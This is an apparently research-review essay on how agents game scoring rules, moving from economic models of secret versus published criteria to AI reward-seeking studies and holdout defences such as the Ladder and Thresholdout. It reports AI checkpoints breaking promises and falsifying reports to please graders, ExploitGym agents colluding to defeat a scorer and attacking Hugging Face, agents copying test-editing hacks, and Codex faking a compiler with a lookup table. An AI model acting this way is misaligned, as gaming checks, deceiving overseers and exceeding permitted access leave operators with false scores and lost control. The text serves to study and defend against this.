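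*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that wants to hire talented workers and judges applicants on two features. The first, such as relevant education, makes workers more productive, and talented workers can acquire it more easily. The second is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knows about it can fake it with almost no effort. While the rule is secret, applicants know about the first feature but can't identify the second. Talented applicants then have little reason to invest in education, because the second feature already sets them apart.

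When the firm publishes the rule, less talented applicants fake the second feature and it stops being informative. Talented applicants then have to invest more in education to stand out. If education is much easier for them, the others can't match them, and the firm hires only talented workers. If it is only slightly easier, both groups invest and the firm can't tell them apart, but it may still gain because everyone it hires is more productive. The firm can have more reason to publish when the second feature is a good predictor, because talented applicants rely on it most in that case while the rule is secret.

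Wang and colleagues find that in most of the cases where the firm prefers to publish its rule, applicants would prefer that it stay secret, because publication forces them to spend more on education.

The same could happen if the bank chose between rival agents partly by how thoroughly they documented their work. Once the agents knew this, all of them could produce long documentation, and the better ones would have to compete on accuracy. But this works only if the bank has a measure of accuracy that the agents can't fake. It also depends on competition between better and worse agents, so we can infer little from it about a single agent in training.

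### When it helps to hide the weights

The best-known economic argument for secrecy concerns people who do only the easiest part of a job. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses a standard model of a worker who divides effort between two tasks. The employer wants a balance, but only the worker knows which task is easier. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the worker neglects one of them.

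The employer can instead publish two sets of weights and toss a coin to decide which one to use. Suppose a worker has 10 units of effort. Under one set, each unit earns 0.8 on task A and 0.2 on task B, and the other set reverses these numbers. Putting all the effort into A earns either 8 or 2, while dividing it equally earns 5 for certain. The average is 5 in both cases, so a risk-averse worker who finds the tasks about equally easy will divide the effort. A worker who doesn't mind risk will put everything into A if it is even slightly easier.

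Risk has a cost, since the employer has to pay risk-averse workers more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't have much need for balance. They also find three settings in which the best secret weights beat every published contract of the same simple kind:

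- The worker has only a slight private preference for one task.
- The worker is very risk-averse, and the employer measures performance almost without error.
- Rewarding both tasks would do little to spread the risk from measurement errors, because the errors are small or tend to occur together.

One of their examples is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine U.S. News. Its published formula gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' job placements and 15% to faculty resources. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and others created jobs for their own graduates. According to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Disclosing Less Due To Gaming*, Robert Morse, who ran the rankings, told law school staff that the magazine now gives fewer details for this reason.

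The example fits the model only partly. A school that doesn't know the weights has less reason to concentrate on test scores at the expense of everything else. But a made-up job still improves its placement figure, so the school has a reason to invent one as long as it expects placements to count for something. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) models people who exploit the rules of classification to look better than they are, and finds that randomising the order of the tests never deters them.

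AI agents are also probably not risk-averse in the way this argument requires. Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximize its average reward. If the bank tossed a coin to choose between the two sets of weights in each training run, the average reward would be the same as with a published weight of 0.5 on each task, and the agent would learn to concentrate on the easier task. An agent might behave more cautiously in a single evaluation, but the bank would have to test that.

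An older argument for secrecy relies less on attitudes to risk and comes from exams in which candidates know the syllabus but not the questions. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would have to learn every part of a subject if they couldn't tell which part the exam would cover.

### Publishing a lottery

A decision-maker can also publish a rule that includes chance, so that people know how likely they are to succeed with each score. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that such a rule can be more accurate than any rule without chance. This can happen when scores have a maximum, because the decision-maker can't raise the cutoff above it.

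In one example, half of the people score 1 and are unqualified, while the other half score 2, the maximum, and are qualified. Changing a 1 into a 2 costs half as much as acceptance is worth. If a deterministic rule accepts only people with a 2, everyone will have a 2, so no deterministic rule is right about more than half of them. A random rule could instead accept every 2 and a random half of the 1s. Changing a 1 into a 2 would then raise the chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is worth only as much as the change costs, so people have no reason to change. This rule is right 75% of the time.

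A lottery can also save effort. In the exam with a bar of 70, qualified candidates with true scores from 60 to 69 have to inflate their scores to pass. Suppose inflating a score by one point takes effort worth a tenth of a pass. The examiner could replace the bar with a chance of passing that rises steadily from 0 at a score of 55 to 1 at a score of 65. Each extra point would then add 0.1 to the chance of passing, which only offsets the effort, so nobody would gain from inflating their score. With ten candidates at every whole-number score, the lottery would get about 25 results wrong. The bar makes no errors, but qualified candidates spend effort worth 55 passes. An examiner who cares about both errors and effort should choose the lottery, while one who cares only about errors should keep the bar.

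Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how hard it is to manipulate, some rule that gives nobody a reason to manipulate achieves the best combined result. As manipulation gets easier, the chance of acceptance under such a rule has to rise more gradually, and the best achievable result gets worse or stays the same.

The lottery works only if candidates can trust the examiner to use it. Once nobody adds any show, the examiner can see the true scores and would make fewer mistakes by passing everyone with 60 or more. Candidates who expect this will start to add show again. Committing to the lottery is easier with a program than with a human examiner, because the designer can build the lottery into the scorer. But an agent that can resubmit its work can try again. With a 20% chance of acceptance each time, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success,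 so the designer would have to make a single draw for each agent.

### Gaming as an excuse for secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers who defend secrecy by warning about gaming may be hiding bias, inefficiency or a lack of effort. School officials in New York City, for example, have defended the secrecy of their admissions lottery partly by saying that parents would game it. Cofone and Strandburg regard public bodies and some companies as acting on the public's behalf, and conclude that these organizations shouldn't decide alone what the public may see.

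They also reply that good measures are hard to game, because there is usually a causal link between such a measure and what it stands for. In their view, disclosure makes harmful gaming much more likely only if all of these conditions hold:

- The measure is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
- People can change the features that the decision-maker discloses.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
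- It improves their score without making them more deserving.

A decision-maker who says that publishing a rule would ruin it is therefore close to admitting that the rule is poor. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the excuse, but a coding agent can meet the second and third conditions much more easily than a loan applicant can, because it can rewrite any part of its submission, often in seconds, while an applicant can't change their age or past defaults.

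Cofone and Strandburg think different people can be given different information. A decision-maker can publish its error rates without helping anyone game the rule. If the errors fall mainly on one group, the decision-maker should have to explain why, and may have to disclose more. An auditor can examine the details that would be risky to publish. The bank could publish how often its classifier wrongly rejects applicants in each age group and show evaluate.py to an auditor. If the script ignored applicants under 25, the auditor could find out without the agent seeing the code.

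### What changes when the agent is software

All these models assume that only the decision-maker can change the rule f. Candidates can change their own features, which f takes as input, but an agent that can edit evaluate.py can change f itself.

The models also assume that manipulation has a cost, and Podimata notes that the decision-maker generally knows it. An agent with write access to the scorer can manipulate its score at almost no cost. In Braverman and Garg's model, a rule removes the incentive to manipulate only if no change to a score raises the chance of acceptance by more than the change costs. If every change is free, every score must have the same chance of acceptance, which makes the score useless. Publishing the bar, hiding it or adding a lottery can't solve this problem, so the designer has to protect the scorer before using these models for guidance.

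A trusted score keeps the rule fixed, but the designer can't use it to learn how easily an agent can game the rule by reading it. If the agent can copy the test labels, its accuracy can reach 1, and the bank can't set a threshold higher than that.

When reading the scorer helps less than this, the designer could try to measure the effect and correct for it. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a decision-maker who doesn't know how hard it is for people to game its rule and learns from their responses over many rounds. The bank could similarly compare an agent's accuracy on tests it can read with its accuracy on tests it can't, and use the difference to estimate how much of the first result is show. But the estimate might not hold for the next model, because models differ so much in how often they exploit a scorer.

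Raising the bar also penalises agents that don't game the score. Suppose an honest agent has a true score of 65 and a dishonest one 60. If the published bar is 70, the dishonest agent inflates its score by 10 points and passes, while the better agent fails. The exam model also treats candidates' willingness to inflate their scores as fixed, but training an agent on the result would make it more willing to do so.

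The bank can avoid much of the price of opacity by leaving the bar at the true standard. In the exam, secrecy hurts qualified candidates because they have to add the right amount of show to pass. If the examiner publishes the syllabus and the true standard of 60, then asks unseen questions, those candidates can pass by answering as well as they can. This is Bentham's arrangement, and for a coding agent it means disclosing the specification but not the test cases. The agent doesn't need to guess what the tests check, although some models guess anyway. If the specification is incomplete, as it was for the diagram tool, secrecy hurts qualified agents again.

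## What agents infer about a rule they cannot see

An agent that cannot read the test cases can still guess what they check. It can draw on the task description, habits from similar tasks in training, and sometimes the results of its earlier attempts. The bank's agent might guess that evaluate.py computes plain accuracy, because most such scripts do. It might then ignore the bank's statement that approving a bad loan costs five times as much as rejecting a good one.

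A guess like this becomes a problem only when the agent follows it instead of doing what the bank asked. A model is reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader can be the scorer used in training or testing, or a system that monitors the model in use.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without any idea that something was scoring it. A reward-seeker may do excellent honest work as long as it believes that the grader rewards honest work. It then behaves exactly like an agent that cares about the task, so a good test result can't distinguish the two agents.

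### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

To tell such agents apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to learn what it believes about its grader, because it can act on a belief without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt to see whether the model follows it doesn't work well either, because the model can recognise the test. In one transcript,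 GPT-5.5 recognised that the conflict between grader and users was a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

The researchers therefore used training to change the model's beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, each set in one of two fictional worlds. In the first world, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second, this is reversed. They trained one copy of the model on about 9,200 documents from the first world and another copy on the same number from the second. The documents describe what the grader rewards and what users prefer, but never show a model acting on this information, so neither copy can imitate an example.

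Both copies then get the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences. Let R be the share of solutions that use comprehensions. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

Suppose the copy that associates comprehensions with the grader uses them 90% of the time, and the copy that associates them with users does so 10% of the time. The gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies use them 60% of the time, the gap is zero, and the model favours neither side. A negative gap means the model favours the users.

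The two preferences have to conflict because otherwise a model may treat one as evidence of the other. In an early version, the documents described only one authority. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and began using them. A model that learns only what the grader rewards might likewise assume that users want the same thing, but it can't please both when users want the opposite.

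Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly toward the grader. They point out that gpt-oss-120b leaned that way before they trained it, and that the user-pleasing version had learned its preference least well. This plausibly explains the error, but the error is still a good reason not to read much into the direction of a small gap.

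### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the model OpenAI released. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing the documents, which should have widened every gap. However, the trend was uneven, and it was weak or mixed on two of the four original sets of tasks.

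A model that chooses a coding style to please its grader does little harm, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The model then had to complete a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

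| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs of one trained copy. When the researchers repeated a different experiment five times with a smaller model, the results varied by only four points, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. The 78-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be noise. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

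The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finished tasks left that rate almost unchanged, but documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. A safety test that suggested honesty was being graded could therefore have made the model look trustworthy.

In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It considered whether the task might be grading honesty. Then it reasoned that the grader probably ran unit tests, that an unfinished task would fail them, and that it should break the promise. It couldn't see the grader, so it acted on its inference about what a grader for this kind of task would probably check.

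### What happens to a model that has learned to hack

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with tests the models could edit, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals on short Python tasks. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the trained version.

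The documents didn't mention editing tests, which have nothing to do with a preference for comprehensions. The training therefore seems to have taught the models a particular trick and also made them more responsive to graders in general. If this holds more widely, one badly protected scorer in training can make an agent more likely to look for what is rewarded in other settings, including those where the designer has hidden the rule.

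### Limits of the measurement

The method measures how strongly a model's choices depend on beliefs that the researchers have given it, mostly in short programming tasks. It can't show how often a model will cheat in ordinary work, and a model that works for days on a research project might behave differently.

A small gap is also ambiguous, because the model may not be reward-seeking or may have failed to recall the documents while working. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and recall was still low on some tasks. Finding no gap in a new model therefore doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

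The size of a single gap may partly depend on how convincing the documents about each authority are. Comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable because every checkpoint gets the same documents. But the comparison over time covers only one training run of one model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally has this effect or that safety training would fail to reverse it. The gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might be seeking approval for its own sake, or trying to avoid retraining so that it can pursue something else later.

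### A false belief about a hidden scorer

Højmark and colleagues chose what their models would believe about the scorer. In practice, agents that face a hidden scorer form their own beliefs about it, which may be wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and return a secret string as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*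 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the specified flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, submitting these strings would have earned a perfect score. But the task instructions had warned that any approach that didn't use the flaw would fail, and agents had read a paper about ExploitGym that led them to expect a second check. They believed that a model would read the record of their work to see how they had obtained the string, although OpenAI ran no such check.

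The agents spent the following days trying to defeat the scorer. They looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, to swap the program they were supposed to attack for an easier one, and to interfere with the scoring. Some gave up their own chance of success to find out how the scorer worked and tell the others. Agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find material there that would reveal how the scorer worked.

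Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. A language model classified the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications carefully. The investigation was also limited to six days on OpenAI's premises and to dates that OpenAI had chosen, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records.

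The incident shows that a hidden scorer can itself become a target. Every agent that wanted to cheat could use the same missing information, so finding it was worth a lot of shared effort. Believing in a stricter check made cheating harder for the agents, but they tried to get around the check instead of giving up.

Secrecy was only one of the causes. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for a way to cheat. Many also had large budgets and could reach services outside their own environments. Nobody has repeated the run with a published scorer. Publishing it would probably have removed the main reason to attack Hugging Face, but agents could then have submitted their strings immediately, leaving OpenAI with false scores. A scorer that actually checked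 how agents obtained the string, combined with tasks they could complete honestly, would have been better than either hiding or publishing the existing scorer.

The agents also had no obvious way to report an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Gomez's reporting tool reduced reward hacking on programming problems with broken tests. A similar tool might have helped here, but nobody has tried one with agents this determined.

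### When one agent tells the others

Suppose that N agents work separately and each has a chance q of discovering how to cheat a hidden scorer. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of discovering how to falsify its score, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. If the agents can't communicate, there will likely be one or two false scores. If they share their work, one discovery could lead to all the scores being false.

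Agents can copy another agent's discovery without having it explained to them. For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta and Duke University trained two small open models to hack a flawed scorer for programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file that made failed tests count as passes. Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the test program before it could record a failure. The researchers then showed each of 14 other models three, five or ten solutions that a hacking model had written for other problems, and asked it to solve 163 problems. The prompt described the examples as team solutions that had passed the automatic grader, without mentioning that many were hacks.

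Hu and colleagues counted a solution as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the flawed scorer and failed a stricter one. For eight of the models, the table shows the share of solutions that were hacks after the model had seen ten examples. A further experiment, in which Gemma's trick passed through a series of agents, explains the last column.

| Model | Examples from Qwen | Examples from Gemma | Gemma's trick after six more agents |
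|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Most of the other open models almost never copied Qwen's or Gemma's trick, perhaps partly because they couldn't reproduce it. When the examples came from versions of Qwen and Gemma without the full hacking training, the rate was at most about 2% for any model, so the hacks in the examples, rather than the prompt, seem to have caused the copying. Models probably copied Qwen's trick more readily than Gemma's because a configuration file looks like a normal part of a project, while a command that ends the program looks out of place.

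GPT-5.5's low rate rose once it received feedback. Hu and colleagues let models revise their failed solutions after seeing the test output. With ten examples from Qwen, GPT-5.5 hacked in about 25% of the cases where its first attempt had failed. Testing only first attempts would have missed this. The tricks also spread through plans in ordinary English. When the hacking version of Qwen planned the work and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the code, Llama hacked up to 41% of the problems, compared with none when it had an ordinary planner.

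### Why a hack can outlast the agent that found it

The last column of the table comes from a chain of six copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first copy received Gemma's solutions, and each later copy received the passing solutions from the copy before it. Gemini usually failed to solve these problems honestly. Over the series, the hacks became more common, and the code comments justifying them became more persuasive. Later copies also put the command that ended the program inside otherwise normal-looking code. By the sixth copy, the examples were far more effective on most models than Gemma's originals.

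Hu and colleagues derive a condition for such growth. Let x be the small share of hacks among the solutions that one agent passes on. If the next agent sees k of these solutions, the chance that they include a hack is about kx. Let a be the probability that seeing one hack leads the agent to write one that passes, and u the probability that it solves a problem honestly when it sees none. The share of hacks among its own passing solutions is then about

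x × (k × a / u).

Hacks become more common if k × a / u is greater than 1 and die out if it is less. For example, suppose an agent sees five solutions (k = 5) and copies each hack it sees 10% of the time (a = 0.1). If it can honestly solve 80% of the problems (u = 0.8), the ratio is 0.63, so a 4% share of hacks falls to 2.5% at the next agent. If it can honestly solve only 30%, the ratio is 1.67 and the share rises to 6.7%. Honest solutions reduce the share of hacks, so hacks spread most easily on problems that agents can't otherwise solve.

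These experiments probably overstate how readily hacks would spread through a well-protected system. The researchers had trained the original models to hack, and all three hacks relied on submitted code that could interfere with the scorer. The stricter scorer blocked them by running the code separately and comparing the returned values. But hacks that exploit weaknesses in the tests themselves could spread in the same way, and running the code separately wouldn't prevent that.

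A designer can keep agents in separate environments and run a stricter check on any solution before other agents may use it as an example. Hu and colleagues also had language models review solutions before release. The reviewers blocked most hacks but rejected some honest work. Most reviewers let more hacks through if they knew that a solution had passed the flawed scorer, so it is safer not to tell them.

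### What hiding the rule still achieves

How much secrecy helps depends on what an agent would need to know to cheat. An agent that guesses the bank measures accuracy still doesn't know the labels of several thousand hidden applications, just as the agents in ImpossibleBench could hardly write special cases for tests they hadn't seen. The agent could still find an exact exploit, but it would have to extract the information through repeated submissions, find a leak or get help from another agent, all of which take effort and may leave traces.

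Secrecy helps much less when an agent needs only a rough guess to exploit the rule, such as guessing that nobody checks the decisions on applicants under 25. A hidden gate for proposed changes to the scorer has a similar weakness, because an agent may learn what the gate accepts from its past decisions.

Hiding the rule also doesn't make an agent want to do the task properly. An agent that has learned to seek reward still has a reason to cheat if it finds a way. The designer can make cheating less attractive by removing impossible tasks. The designer can also make guesses about the scorer less harmful by checking everything that matters in the specification, because the agent's best guess about the hidden rule is then the specification itself. But if a reward-seeking agent treats young applicants carefully because it expects the bank to check, it loses that reason once it believes the checks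 have stopped.

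## Score on held-out evaluations and limit how often they are used

A held-out evaluation scores an agent's finished work on tests or data that the agent didn't see while working. The bank could set aside 1,000 loan applications, let the agent develop its classifier on others, and measure accuracy on those 1,000 at the end. Code written specially for the visible cases won't raise this score, so the score is a better guide to next year's accuracy.

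The hidden tests should check only what the specification already requires, because otherwise they fail honest work. The agent must not be able to access them. The agent and anyone choosing between its attempts should rarely see the results, since each result reveals something about the hidden data.

One way to keep data from an agent is to assemble it after the agent has stopped. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) did this with an agent that searched for better forecasting methods. The held-out period ran from 2017 to 2025, so, as the paper points out, an agent with internet access could still have downloaded some of the figures. The bank could avoid this by using loans it issues after the agent has finished, but it might have to wait years to learn which of them default.

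### Hidden tests that combine features

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's code. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads a data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The measure is

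gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A reference solution passes both sets, so the tests are at least consistent with each other.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored on average about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. In one typical failure, an agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The database had separate code for each command, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had created.

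Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the number of ways features can interact grows faster than the number of visible tests. The number of visible tests barely grows, averaging 53 for short tasks and 54 for long ones, although the long programs are about nine times the size. Some of the trend may therefore come from having fewer tests relative to program size.

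### Cheating or inability

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it may also measure inability. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a model that can't design a database will fail the hidden tests even if it isn't gaming anything. They also say that code with disconnected features isn't deliberate hacking, and they found few deliberate exploits.

SpecBench also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, and whose development had not used the benchmark. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs, so nobody had noticed the problem.

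Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was asked to write a C compiler and wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, although it had shown it could write a compiler, it ran the visible test programs through an existing one and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its new "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software kept this version because it compared only visible scores.

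The cause of a large gap matters little when deciding whether to use a program, because the program doesn't work either way. It matters more when deciding what to change, and finding it usually means reading the code. Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap rose by 25 points. The database result is also weak evidence, because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points. Hidden tests may not be the best way to detect cheating either. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark, EvilGenie, in which model judges did better.

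### How repeated use wears out a test set

Every score is partly luck. If a classifier's true accuracy is 0.80 and the bank tests it on 1,000 applications, the standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

A single score is about as likely to be too high as too low. But if the bank scores many classifiers and keeps the best, it tends to pick one whose score is too high. The table shows the average overestimate when all the classifiers are equally good and their scoring errors are independent.

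| Classifiers scored | How much the best score overstates true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points |

The best of 1,000 classifiers would appear to have an accuracy of about 0.84. On fresh data, it would average 0.80 again.

Real candidates are rarely independent, because similar classifiers get the same applications right and wrong. The difference between two independent classifiers' scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, but if the classifiers disagree on only 5% of the applications, the standard error is about 0.7. *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measured the bias in the authors' own program, which tries many models and had been reporting the best test score it found. The bias reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the usual formula for independent candidates predicts.

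Even so, the bias affected the program's ranking, as a small bias can when rivals are close. Zhang and Zhao had compared the program with two established rivals on hundreds of datasets. When they chose models on separate data and gave all three programs equal computing time, the program's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attribute 4.8 percentage points of that drop to choosing models on the test set and most of the rest to computing time.

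An agent that uses earlier scores to design its next submission can inflate its score far more. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack in *The Ladder*. Suppose 1,000 hidden labels are coin flips, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The attacker submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, the best of which will score about 55%. The attacker then keeps every set that scored at least 50% and takes a majority vote among them for each label. On average, the kept sets are slightly better than chance on these labels. The vote combines their small advantages and scores about 71%, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

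An honest analyst can make much the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50%.

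### Counting what the replies reveal

Dwork and colleagues also explain how to limit the damage by counting possible replies. If all the replies an agent receives fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible series of replies. The agent can therefore end up with at most 2^b different classifiers, and the held-out set has to be accurate for all of them. With n held-out items, a standard bound says that, with 95% confidence, the final score overstates true accuracy by at most

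√((b × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

For 1,000 items and no earlier replies, the bound is 3.9 points. After ten yes-or-no replies, it is 7.0 points. A full accuracy score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, or about ten bits, so ten full scores raise the bound to 19 points. These are worst cases, but they show why it helps to keep replies both short and few.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard. It reports a new score only if it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. The organiser first chooses a step, such as one percentage point. For each submission, the Ladder then does the following:

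1. It computes the score on the hidden data.
2. It compares this score with the best one it has reported so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, it rounds the score to the nearest step and reports it.
4. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

| Submission | Score on hidden data | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 81% |
| 4 | 79.5% | 81% |
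| 5 | 82.6% | 83% |

The entrant can't tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or much worse. This makes it hard to find guesses that scored slightly better by luck and combine them by majority vote.

The reported score can rise only a limited number of times, so there are relatively few possible series of replies. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that, with a suitable step, the reported best is probably close to the true best, whatever strategy the entrant uses. For k submissions and n hidden items, the error is at most proportional to

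(log k / n)^(1/3).

Increasing the number of submissions from 1,000 to a million raises this bound by only 26%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the majority-vote attack grows roughly with √(k/n), so the same increase could multiply a small error by about 30.

The guarantee is weak for small test sets. For 1,000 submissions and 1,000 items, the theorem allows an error of about 36 points even with the best choice of step. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments, which used a version that sets the step automatically from how much two submissions' errors differ. With 4,000 hidden labels, the majority-vote attack gained no more than expected from picking the luckiest random guess. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as the original. Entrants had hardly overfitted in that competition, so this result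 shows only that the Ladder did little harm there.

An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit, because each account has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an AI agent that share their results can get around the limit in the same way, so a designer should make them share one Ladder.

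### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares each result on the held-out data with the same result on the training data. Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the bank's agent submits a classifier that scores 86% in training. If it scores 84% on the held-out data, the difference is below the threshold, so Thresholdout returns the training score of 86%. The agent already had that score, so it learns only that the two scores are close.

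If the classifier scores 78% on the held-out data, Thresholdout returns 78% plus a small random error and subtracts one from a budget. It stops returning results once the budget runs out. It also adds random noise to the threshold, so that an agent can't work out a held-out score by submitting classifiers close to the threshold.

While the budget lasts, all the replies are probably within a chosen tolerance of the true values, however the agent picks its questions. Because only overfitted submissions use up the budget, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. But for 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the proof requires about seven million held-out items per unit of budget.

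Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and a held-out set of only 10,000 examples, but the simulated analyst still didn't overfit to it. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst also found a classifier that really worked. These results are encouraging, but they come from one way of analysing artificial data, not from an agent looking for weaknesses in Thresholdout.

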